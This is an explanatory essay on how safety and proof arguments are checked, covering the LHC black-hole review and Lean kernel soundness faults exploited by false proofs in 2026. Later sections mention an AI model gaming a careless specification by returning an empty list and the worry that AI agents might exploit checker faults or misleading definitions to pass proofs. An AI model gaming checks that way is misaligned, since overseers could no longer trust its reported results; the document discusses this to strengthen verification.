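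A separate argument reduces the risk from a flaw in the first if the two do not share the same weaknesses. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for combining several such arguments, but they wanted a group that included more than physicists to examine the case before the LHC started.

### Who reviewed the safety case

CERN's management commissioned the 2008 review. The report lists four of its five authors as members of CERN's Theory Division, and Johnson says that an earlier version listed the fifth there too. One of them, Mangano, had co-written the paper that the group relied on for its main argument. His co-author, Giddings, worked at the University of California, but in 2006 CERN had granted him a visiting position, which he took up in 2009. A panel from CERN's scientific advisory committee reviewed the report. CERN had described its earlier panel, which reported in 2003, as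 independent, although one of the six members worked for CERN.

A disaster would have killed the physicists too, so it is hard to believe that they hid a danger they knew about. But people can also fail to look for a danger they don't want to find. Johnson describes physicists as afraid of losing their machines. In 1993 the United States Congress had cancelled a larger collider in Texas after spending two billion dollars on it. Interests can also conflict. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that a delay at RHIC could have benefited CERN, yet Dar and colleagues, who all worked in CERN's Theory Division, declared RHIC safe. But CERN was planning similar collisions and would have faced the same fears.

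The reasons for thinking that colliders are safe changed several times. In 1999 the Brookhaven panel wrote that a collider able to make dangerous black holes was "a pipe dream". After the work on extra dimensions, CERN accepted in its 2003 report that the LHC might make black holes but said they would evaporate. In 2004 William Unruh, a leading expert on black-hole radiation, called evaporation an open question in a paper he co-wrote, though he later said that physics would have to be very weird for it not to happen. The 2008 review added the argument from dense stars.

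Johnson sees a pattern of retreat, in which each argument sounded certain until someone found a weakness. Honest scientists would also replace weaker arguments with stronger ones, and the 2008 argument is stronger because it does not depend on black holes evaporating. The reviewers' verdict was always "safe", and outsiders could not tell how likely they were to give a different one. Outsiders had the same difficulty with the committee that accepted Mochizuki's papers.

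CERN told its critics there was "no basis for any concerns". Its best-known critic was Otto Rössler, a chaos theorist who calculated that a black hole might consume the Earth in little more than five years. CERN asked Hermann Nicolai, of a Max Planck institute in Germany, to respond. Nicolai found Rössler's argument invalid and inconsistent, and CERN published his comments on its website. Asking someone from another institution was sensible, but Nicolai was answering a weak critic rather than looking for the best case against the LHC. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent had proposed giving that job to a second team, which would play devil's advocate.

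### The lawsuits and Johnson's proposal

CERN is an intergovernmental organisation with legal immunity in Switzerland and France, so opponents of the LHC sued governments instead. In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the United States from supporting the project. The court dismissed the case that September for lack of jurisdiction, because American involvement was too small to bring the LHC under the environmental law that Wagner and Sancho cited. An appeal court upheld the dismissal in 2010 because a speculative fear of future harm was not enough to bring a case, and because the American government did not control the LHC.

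In Germany, a woman asked the courts to order the federal government to act against the experiments. The administrative courts refused an emergency order, and in February 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court declined to take up her complaint. It reasoned that she had to explain coherently how the harm could occur, and that general distrust of physics was not enough, however great the harm. This rule prevents Pascal's mugging, in which a claim of enormous harm forces action however improbable the harm is, but it also requires a layperson to produce a scientific argument against the laboratory's physicists. The Cologne administrative court dismissed her main claim in 2011.

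Johnson wanted judges to be able to assess such a case without redoing the physics. He proposed that they examine four ways in which a scientific argument can go wrong, and the history of the colliders offers evidence on each:

- Defective theory. Physicists' view of whether a collider could make black holes changed within two years, and nobody has observed Hawking radiation.
- Faulty work. Dar and colleagues misread their own bound when they wrote about 500 million years.
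- Credulity and neglect. RHIC ran for five years before anyone noticed the problem with using our own survival as evidence.
- Bias and influence. At least four of the five authors of the 2008 review worked for CERN, and one of them had co-written the paper it relied on most.

A judge can investigate all of this with ordinary legal skills, much as Goldman's novice checks experts' interests and track records. The answers help to estimate the chance that an argument is flawed, but not the chance of harm if it is. A judge who stopped there could find grounds to halt almost any experiment at the edge of knowledge. To estimate the chance of harm, the judge would need scientists with no stake in the result, who would be hard to find in particle physics because about half the world's particle physicists work on CERN's experiments. But the judge could ask astronomers who study white dwarfs whether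 the eight stars are as old as Giddings and Mangano say, and whether the stars' magnetic fields are weak enough.

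## The false proofs that Lean accepted in 2026

A program can check a formal proof, unlike the physical argument that the Large Hadron Collider is safe, but the check is reliable only if the program works correctly. In July 2026, Lean and a second checker by a different programmer both accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous conjecture about whole numbers. The disproof exploited a fault in each checker. Their developers have fixed both faults, and Lean now comes with several other checkers, two of which have correctness proofs of their own.

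### Trusting the kernel instead of the author

Lean's users do not have to trust whoever or whatever found a proof, as long as they can trust the kernel that checks it. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as a program with the minimum machinery needed to build expressions in Lean's logic and check them.

A proof assistant needs more than a small kernel to meet the de Bruijn criterion, named after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn. It must write out each proof in full, in a form simple enough for a small separate program to check. Anyone who distrusts the proof assistant can then write such a program or use somebody else's.

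In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1998), the computer scientist Robert Pollack explained that a simple checker can determine whether a file contains a valid derivation, but not whether the theorem means what its author claims.

Even a checker with perfect source code may go wrong when it runs. In a 1984 lecture Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described how to alter a compiler so that it adds a secret way in whenever it compiles the program that checks users' passwords. The altered compiler also makes the same alteration to every new copy of itself that it compiles, so the culprit can then restore the original source code, and someone who read the source of both programs would find nothing wrong. A compiler altered in this way could corrupt a proof checker, and so could an ordinary compiler bug.

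### Searching for contradictions

People usually demonstrate a soundness bug by proving a contradiction, because every other statement follows from one. For example, if a checker accepts that 0 = 1, multiplying both sides by any number n gives 0 = n, so every number equals zero. In Lean and Rocq, people usually prove "False", a statement that is false by definition and from which a user can derive any other statement in one step.

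In March 2026, a search with an AI model found seven proofs of False in Rocq and none in the official Lean kernel, although it found some in unofficial Lean checkers. Experts did not help equally with the two systems, so these results do not show that Lean's kernel was safer than Rocq's. Four months later, Lean's developers had to repair their kernel twice in a week.

Lean's developers released the first repair on 22 July. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin found the fault with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. To exploit it, an attacker had to run a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The developers had known about this weakness for years. In a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2023), Sebastian Ullrich called the arrangement "inherently problematic for absolute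 soundness". For proofs that might be dishonest, the developers recommend a separate tool called comparator, which this fault did not affect.

### The disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Extensive testing had found no exception.

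Kumar's files contained no "sorry", the word that stands in for a missing proof in both Lean and Isabelle. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, the main external checker for Lean. Chris Bailey wrote nanoda in the programming language Rust.

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. A proof of False can only mean that the checker is wrong, whereas Kumar's files could have been taken to show that some number never reaches 1. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after his report and released it the same day. According to the release notes (Lean, 2026), this fault, unlike the previous one, could get a false proof past comparator.

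Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, published a diagnosis on 1 August (de Moura 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). The fault was in how Lean's kernel handled inductive types, which define a kind of object by listing the ways to build one. For example, a family tree might be defined as a person together with a list of smaller family trees. This definition is "nested" because it uses family trees inside another type, the list. The kernel converts nested definitions into a simpler form, but in certain unusual definitions the conversion dropped one part, so the kernel never checked it. De Moura calls this a programming mistake rather than a flaw in Lean's logic, because the logic's rules forbade such definitions and the kernel failed to enforce those rules.

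Nanoda checked the part that Lean's kernel had missed. However, the old version lacked an unrelated check, and the disproof was built so that the old nanoda would accept the part Lean's kernel never inspected. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's fault, and a corrected version existed before Kumar published.

A mathematician writing ordinary Lean could not have triggered the kernel's fault by accident, because other parts of Lean catch the bad definition before it reaches the kernel. The disproof used metaprogramming, in which a user's program hands material directly to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting metaprogramming, but de Moura rejected this. An attacker can also tamper with the files in which Lean stores finished proofs, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions on its own. A restriction would also have enlarged the trusted computing base, since Lean's soundness would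 then depend on the code that enforced it.

### When two checkers fail together

De Moura concluded that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed two different faults in two programs. But Paulson (2026), the creator of Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared storing full proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere, then finding that the spare doesn't work either when the first car breaks down.

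Some evidence on the other side appeared within days, when Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to find further mistakes in Lean's kernel. De Moura reports that nanoda caught all of them. Nobody had tried to pass off a false theorem using these mistakes, so this is not quite the case Paulson asked for, but it does show that nanoda would have stopped anyone who knew only about these mistakes.

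A second checker helps more against accidental errors than against deliberate ones. A false proof written in good faith gets past both checkers only if it happens to hit a fault in each. Someone who wants a false proof accepted can look for the faults first and design the proof around them, so they only need both faults to exist at the same time. Suppose that on any given day there is a one in ten chance that someone knows of an unrepaired fault in a particular checker. If the checkers are independent, the chance that faults are known in two of them at once is one in a hundred, and for three it is one in a thousand.

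Real checkers are less independent than that. Kumar believes it was a coincidence that the nanoda fault had just been reported, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report. Joachim Breitner, another Lean developer, suggested that both discoveries came at about the same time because AI models had recently become good enough to make them. A new model can make faults easier to find in every checker at once, so the chances can no longer simply be multiplied together.

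A checker can also have the same faults as another because its code was copied. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean is written in Lean, while the official kernel is written in C++, but its treatment of inductive types is a port of the official code. It therefore had the same fault, and running it as well would have added no protection in July. The Kernel Arena, a website from Lean that runs checkers on a shared set of tests, carries a warning that lean4lean is "not really an independent implementation". An outsider who counted three checkers by three programmers in three languages would have overestimated the protection they gave. It is more useful to know whether each checker's author worked from a description of Lean's logic or from another checker's code.

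Copying the official kernel closely also has a benefit, because a proof that the copy is correct is then better evidence about the official kernel. Carneiro is working on such a proof for lean4lean. De Moura thinks finishing it for inductive types would have exposed the July fault, but that part was still missing.

### Lean's escalating checks

Lean's manual sets out a series of checks for a user who receives a proof from somebody else. It distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead. An AI-written proof that nobody has reviewed counts as possibly malicious, whatever its owner intended. The table follows the version of the manual published before the July events.

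| Check | What it adds | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Two blue ticks beside the theorem | The kernel has accepted a complete proof of this theorem | The authors of imported files, who may have left gaps or added false axioms |
| List of axioms | Reveals gaps and extra axioms anywhere behind the theorem | That nobody has bypassed the kernel |
| Replay of the stored proofs | Runs the stored proofs through the kernel again | That the stored files are well formed, and that nobody has compromised the computer or changed how Lean reads the statement |
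| Comparator | Isolates the author's code, replays the proof outside that isolated area, and compares the theorem with the user's own copy of the statement | The isolation, comparator itself, Lean's logic, and that the checkers do not all have faults the proof can exploit |

At every level the user also has to trust that the formal statement means what it appears to mean.

The advice about comparator has become stricter. An earlier version of the Lean manual suggested it only for high-risk cases, such as competitions with large prizes, and comparator then used only the official kernel. By June 2026 the high-risk cases included "unaligned AI", and comparator could also run a second kernel, nanoda. Nanoda was optional in Lean's instructions, so someone could follow them and still rely on one kernel. After July the online version of comparator began running nanoda by default. The current manual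 recommends comparator for any proof that might be malicious, which includes every unreviewed proof by an AI.

The simpler checks are still worth doing. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a very short false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which exploited Lean's runtime and not its kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) points out that the list of axioms revealed the problem. Genuine proofs normally use at most three standard axioms. This one used a fourth, which recorded that Lean had run a compiled program and accepted its answer without proof. Mathematicians sometimes allow this because compiled programs calculate much faster than the kernel, but it adds the compiler and the runtime to the trusted computing base.

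None of these checks detects a misleading theorem. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) tested this with Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The paper's version looks similar but uses a subtraction that stops at zero, so that 6 − 20 counts as 0. As a result, it only requires two primes that add up to no more than the target. The primes 3 and 3 satisfy it for every even number from 6 upwards, even though they only add up to 6. The proof passed all six kernel checks in the online version of comparator. Adding a seventh kernel would not have helped, because the statement is true and the checks were right to accept its proof.

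Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, shows that the mismatch can be much plainer. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of which contained theorems accompanied by Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so. One of these papers claims to settle a question open since 1960, but its code proves a weaker corollary.

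Reading the statement can also be a large job. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the definitions behind its statement take up about 5,600 lines. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that they are right, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. The proof is reasonable evidence against careless mistakes but much weaker evidence against a deliberate change, since Karazoupis's false version of Goldbach was easier to prove than the real one.

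### What belongs in a kernel

Paulson thinks the July fault reflects a decision to include rules for inductive types in Lean's kernel. A mistake in the code for these rules can let in a contradiction. Isabelle and HOL Light construct such types from a much smaller set of principles. If the construction contains a mistake, the kernel rejects it, and the user ends up without a definition rather than with a false theorem.

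Paulson borrows from Bertrand Russell, who compared assuming what one wants to theft and deriving it to "honest toil". Paulson admits that the toil is laborious. To define a recursive function, for example, one must first prove from more basic principles that a function with the desired behaviour exists. But this work only has to be done once, and any number of users can then rely on it without enlarging the kernel.

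He also questions the de Bruijn criterion. In the 1970s Robin Milner designed a programming language in which only the kernel can create an object of the type "theorem". Other code can combine theorems only by asking the kernel to apply a rule. A proof assistant built this way does not need to store proofs, which saves a lot of memory, but it leaves a second checker with no proof to read. When Adams wanted to recheck the main part of the Kepler proof in another proof assistant, he first had to record about 1.3 billion steps.

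Paulson created Isabelle, so he has an interest in this argument, but he does not use it to recommend his own system. He concedes that Isabelle has had soundness bugs, and that anyone whose main concern is soundness should choose HOL Light or HOL4. He also mentions that several of Rocq's soundness bugs came from rules for recursive functions in its kernel. According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), periodic news of unsoundness in Rocq was one reason Lean's designers wanted a leaner kernel.

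Work on Lean since July supports Paulson's view that the kernel could contain less. In August Breitner released a tool that takes any inductive type in Lean, constructs an equivalent from five basic types, and proves that the equivalent behaves correctly. Lean's developers are also simplifying the kernel's logic. But they have kept stored proofs, and de Moura regards being able to check a proof in a separate process as one of the main advantages of storing them.

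### Checkers that come with a proof

Writing more checkers reduces the chance that all of them fail on the same proof, but each may still have faults that nobody has found. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) counts 36 checkers in the Kernel Arena and argues that the real remedy is a checker proven never to accept a false statement.

Breitner began on 30 July with a different idea, a checker that would justify every step in a simpler logical system as it ran. This would have shown that each proof it accepted was sound, but not that the checker was reliable in general. It could handle a sizeable part of Lean's main library, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow to be practical. He then turned to con-leche, for which the hard work could be done once, in advance.

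Anthropic's Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. A model interprets the types in a Lean file as sets, so that every theorem con-leche has accepted is true. The proposition False is false in every model, so con-leche can never accept a proof of it. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that con-leche executes about 30 per cent fewer instructions than the official kernel and checks the main library in about 100 seconds.

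The proof still depends on assumptions. One is that the set theory is consistent. Some outside assumption is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Another assumption is that the proof about con-leche, which the official Lean kernel checked, is valid. This is close to the self-checking verifier that Abramson made fun of in 1979, but it is better because one program checked another. An undiscovered fault in the official kernel could still, in principle, have let through a bad proof. Because of that risk, and because an AI wrote the proof, it matters that a person supervised the work and that other checkers can repeat the check.

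The compiler and runtime must still be trusted, as Thompson warned. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then proved with a verification tool that the translation, called con-ron, follows con-leche's checking method. Con-leche and con-ron use different compilers and supporting software, so a fault in any of these is unlikely to affect both checkers, but a mistake in their shared specification could. Lean has included con-leche and con-ron since October 2026, along with nanoda and lean4lean, and a single command runs them all.

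Candle, which Paulson calls "the ultimate" choice for soundness, deals with the compiler more directly. It is a verified version of HOL Light, written in a language whose compiler is also verified, so its proof of soundness extends to the machine code. The user still has to trust the processor. Candle checks proofs written for HOL Light, not Lean, so it cannot check the large body of mathematics that exists only in Lean.

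The proof for lean4lean may be nearly finished. In October de Moura expected it within a few months, and by December Breitner had heard rumours that an AI had completed it, but nobody had published the result. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Nanoda, con-leche and lean4lean have all accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

It is unclear how often malicious proofs will turn up. Much of this work was motivated by the worry that an AI agent told to prove something difficult might look for a fault in the checker instead. Breitner has not seen an agent try this with Lean unless someone asked it to, and dismisses reports to the contrary as publicity stunts. But an AI model has already exploited a careless specification by returning an empty list, so it would be unwise to assume that agents will never look for faults in the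 checker.

The size of AI-written proofs is a more immediate obstacle. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. When the company asked Buzzard to look at it, his computer ran out of memory, and he could not confirm that Lean accepted the proof until Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Another project has more than 50 million lines, and some people are proposing libraries of over a billion. De Moura acknowledges that the current way of using external checkers does not work at that scale. Until that changes, the longest proofs, which people are least able to read, will also be the hardest to check a second time.

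## The Riemann hypothesis, certified before anyone could read the proof

The Riemann hypothesis was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics until 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof. He had found it with Claude and published it as about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper setting out the argument. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its main library, mathlib, certified the proof as correct. Nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain it from beginning to end.

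The hypothesis is about the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, this is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function in a standard way to every complex number except 1. A complex number has a real part and an imaginary part, so it marks a point on a plane. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann suggested that all these other points have a real part of exactly ½, which would put them on one straight line.

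The zeros determine how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. For example, a standard formula estimates that there are about 78,628 primes below a million. The true number is 78,498, so the error is 130. If the hypothesis is true, the error for the primes up to x is less than

√x · log x / 8π

for every x from 2,657 upwards. For a million this limit is about 550. Computers can count the primes below a million, but only a proof can cover every x. Thousands of published results assume the hypothesis, according to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*.

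### A proof in code only

The release consisted of 175,187 files containing around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and almost no comments. A four-page note accompanied it, describing the ideas in fragments. Alpöge and Claude had also drafted a version in ordinary prose, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and Alpöge chose not to publish it. He wrote that he had not mastered large parts of the argument.

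Readers soon worked out the general plan. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides it into three steps:

- Alpöge and Claude show that a certain weighted sum over the primes up to x exceeds its expected value by hardly more than √x, throughout some stretches of numbers as far out as anyone likes.
- A zero with a real part above ½ would make the sum swing further than that. If the real part were 0.6, for instance, the swings would grow like x^0.6. When x is 10²⁰, that is about 10¹², against 10¹⁰ for √x. So there are no such zeros.
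- Apart from −2, −4 and so on, the zeros come in pairs that mirror each other across the line. If there are none on the right, there are none on the left either.

The last two steps use well-understood methods. The first is the difficult one, and most of the code builds the tools for it. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that the final argument needs only 6.6 per cent of the code, and much of the rest is established theory that mathlib had never included.

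### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about any Lean proof, particularly one by an AI. Does the theorem as written in Lean mean what mathematicians take it to mean? Can other people compile the files? Is the theorem they prove really the one that was stated? Does the proof exploit a fault in the kernel? The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all four in the proof's favour.

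Alpöge stated the Riemann hypothesis using the definition already in mathlib. That definition comes from a project that *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described 16 months earlier, so nobody could have written it to suit this proof. Experts in Lean and in number theory had also examined it since then.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT was the first to compile the code, followed by Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University, according to press reports summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Within a day dozens of people had compiled it, and all got the same exported proof file. One run was in a sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer. Xena recommends this precaution for AI-written code, which could in theory delete the user's files.

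The third question is necessary because the last line of a Lean file can look right and mean something else. Suppose a file redefined the zeta function to equal 1 wherever the sum above does not settle on a value. The new function would never be zero, so "every zero lies on the line" would be true only because there were no zeros. To rule this out, members of the Lean community wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports only mathlib. Two programs, comparator and con-leche, then compared this file with the theorem Alpöge had proved, including the definitions behind it, and both found a match.

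For the fourth question, people ran the exported proof through several checkers written in different programming languages. Sutherland records that con-leche took 3 minutes 15 seconds on a large machine and nanoda almost 28 minutes. Con-leche and con-ron, which have correctness proofs of their own, both accepted the proof, which answers much of the worry left by the summer's kernel faults. The older copies of con-leche and con-ron that shipped with Lean could not process the file because they did not support one kind of definition in it. An outsider who saw only that result could have mistaken it for a rejection of the proof.

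The certificate slightly overstated which checks were complete. It lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof, but Maier found that the kernel was still working through that file the next morning. The kernel had already replayed all 175,187 compiled files one at a time, though, so it had accepted every part of the proof in another form.

More importantly, Claude did not write all the checkers. It helped to find the proof and wrote con-leche, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so a sceptic could have objected to relying on con-leche alone. But a person wrote nanoda years before, and other programmers contributed checkers in C# and Java. Sutherland also published the proof file and his logs, so anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory can repeat the fastest check in a few minutes. He told *Scientific American*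 that the chance "anything is fishy here is approximately zero".

### What was certified, and what has been checked since

The certificate covers only the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge had also announced a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a larger family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions. These functions help count primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Mathematicians often use the same name for the claim about still broader families, which his theorems do not cover.

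Sutherland's comparison had confirmed all five of Alpöge's main theorems on the first day, but this showed less for the generalised hypothesis than for the original. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains that the statements about L-functions came from the release itself, not from mathlib. A program can confirm that Alpöge proved these statements, but a person has to read them to judge whether they are the right ones. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, has since published an explanation of why they are. He also compiled the code himself and checked it with Lean's kernel and nanoda, as he describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

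On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a much shorter proof of the same five theorems. Volunteers had already tried deleting code that the theorems did not use, but this removed at most 8 per cent of the original and the result never compiled. Sernau's group rewrote the proof instead, and their shortest version has about 76,000 lines. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine. The new version takes one or two hours on an ordinary 12-core computer, so far more people can check it.

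Rubinstein ran the compact version through comparator in its strictest mode. After five hours, all six kernels had accepted it, including the official one. The compact version proves the same theorems as the original file, so anyone still waiting for the official kernel to check the original could now rely on the compact version instead.

### Reading a formal statement

The statement of the Riemann hypothesis in mathlib is two lines long. It means that for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is ½. Without the exclusion of negative even integers, the statement would be false, because ζ(−2) = 0. The number 1 is excluded because Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so mathlib has to give ζ an artificial value at 1, where the actual function is infinite. Excluding 1 keeps that value from affecting the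 theorem.

A slip in such a statement can make it too strong or too weak. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is too strong. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3, but in Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement is therefore false, and Lean will never accept a proof of it unless the checker has a fault.

The L-function statements avoid a similar trap. They cover only zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. One of the functions is the zeta sum with the even numbers left out:

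1 + 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ + 1/7ˢ + … = (1 − 1/2ˢ) · ζ(s)

The first factor on the right is zero whenever 2ˢ = 1. This happens at infinitely many points with real part 0, the first about 9.06 above the origin. These points would have made the statement false if its condition had been "at least 0" instead of "greater than 0".

Once someone has a valid proof, the danger is a statement that is too weak, because a weak statement may be easy to prove. For the Riemann hypothesis there is unusually good evidence against this. Guy Robin proved in 1984 that the hypothesis is equivalent to an inequality about divisors: for every whole number n above 5,040, the divisors of n add up to less than

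e^γ · n · log log n,

where e^γ is about 1.781. The divisors of 5,040 add up to 19,344, just above the limit of about 19,237, and the hypothesis is true exactly if no larger number exceeds its limit. Maier reports that people combined Alpöge's theorem with existing Lean code to prove Robin's inequality, and that comparator accepted the result. Mathlib's version of the hypothesis is therefore strong enough to imply Robin's inequality, which in turn implies the real hypothesis. A reader who distrusts mathlib's definition of the zeta function can check the much simpler statement about divisors.

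Few theorems have such a convenient equivalent, and many have much longer statements. A proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, needed more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of mathlib, so an expert who approved only the final line of that file would have checked very little of it.

Nobody appears to have measured how often AI-written proofs pass by changing a definition or assuming the result. In December 2025, Jason Rute wrote in the Zulip Chat Archive that he thought such misleading proofs had been rare so far. The tricks are easy to demonstrate. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built small files that appear to prove falsehoods such as 2 + 2 = 5. The list of axioms exposed the two files that assumed what they claimed to prove, but three with misleading definitions passed every automatic check.

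*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, by a group interested in secure programming, announced a bet that within a year an AI-written proof of a significant result would pass comparator and experts would need at least 48 hours to discover that it was flawed. The certificate for the Riemann hypothesis came out in less than 48 hours. The statement was old and the checkers had finished, so the speed alone is no reason for doubt, but a day would not be enough for a theorem with thousands of lines of new definitions.

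### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, six weeks before Alpöge's release, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers at once, claiming full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Its models had spent an average of three hours on each result. Buzzard estimates that about 45 per cent of the papers came with some Lean code. Richard De Millo and Richard Lipton put the number verified by Lean at 162, or 22 per cent. The figures may differ partly because they count different things, since some of the code proves only a minor result from its paper.

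OpenAI later retracted three papers because of a sign error, and De Millo and Lipton add that it revised several others. None of the three retracted papers had Lean code. This is very weak evidence that Lean catches such mistakes, because more than half of all the papers had no Lean code. If the three shared a single error, that one mistake could easily have fallen among the papers without Lean code by chance.

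A correct Lean proof may not show that the accompanying paper is correct. Torres describes a study in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations did not correspond to the written one. The theorem can still be true and proved, but Lean has not checked the written argument. Alpöge's release avoided this problem because it had no written proof.

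On the day Alpöge released a proof that people could rely on without being able to read it, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that people could read. Alessandro Masullo had written it without AI, and another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had already spent months on it. Within about eight hours of posting it, Vakil reported that readers had found problems with the help of AI models, so people could not rely on the proof.

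### De Millo and Lipton return to the argument

De Millo and Lipton were two of the three critics of program verification in 1979. *The Industrialization of Noise*, their response to OpenAI's papers, calls the release "industrial pollution" and makes three objections to automated proof in general. It does not discuss Alpöge's proof, which is a good test of all three objections.

De Millo and Lipton begin with specification. In 1750 Leonhard Euler stated that for any solid with flat faces, the number of corners, minus the edges, plus the faces, is 2. For a cube this is 8 − 12 + 6. But a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it gives 4. Mathematicians argued for about a hundred years before they found the definition that excludes such shapes. De Millo and Lipton conclude that a machine can prove a theorem perfectly and still have the wrong definitions, and that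 people have to discover the error.

This objection applies to many of OpenAI's papers, whose readers have to examine new definitions before they can learn anything from the Lean code. It has little force against Alpöge's main theorem, because mathematicians settled what the Riemann hypothesis means long ago and others had written its formal statement before the proof existed.

The second objection is that any checker must itself be checked. Someone who accepts a Lean proof has to trust the kernel, the compiler and the operating system, and De Millo and Lipton cite the summer's kernel faults as proof that this trust is misplaced. They are wrong to say that a reader must also trust the AI model's chain of reasoning, because the kernel checks the finished proof regardless of what produced it. They also attribute the failure of two checkers on the Collatz disproof to shared blind spots, but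 the two checkers had different faults.

Con-leche does not end the regress, but a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have had to exploit a fault in every checker that accepted it. *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) makes a more modest version of the objection. Its author, the mathematician Benjamin Friedman, believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", because he has not studied the proofs himself. Hardwig would have agreed that it is an appeal to authority, but added that such a belief can still be rational.

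In their last objection, which they call utility, De Millo and Lipton grant that the statement and the checker are both perfect and ask what use the proof is. To them, a machine-checked proof conveys a single bit of information, "verified" or "not verified". Mathematicians value proofs for ideas they can use elsewhere, and they can't get those ideas from a proof that nobody can read.

Learning only that a theorem is true can be worth a lot to someone who wants to use it. For example, Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers in 1976 that is guaranteed to give the right answer only if the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions. De Millo and Lipton anticipate this point and reply that mathematicians do not go through the literature removing the word "if", and that a result which depends on a conjecture is valuable either way. That may be true of mathematicians,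 but someone who relies on Miller's test needs to know whether the hypothesis is true. Thomas Hales, who organised the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, takes a similar view in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). He cares most that mathematics is consistent and that science can rely on it.

### Verifying a proof and digesting it

Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, separates whether a proof has been checked from how far people have absorbed its ideas, which De Millo and Lipton treat as one thing. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), written on the day of Alpöge's release, Tao ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" their ideas were. A readable proof about the Euler equations of fluid flow came first. A proof about the Navier–Stokes equations came second, because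 its strategy was clear but it still needed a proper write-up. Alpöge's proof came last. All three had Lean versions, so the ranking did not depend on whether Lean accepted them.

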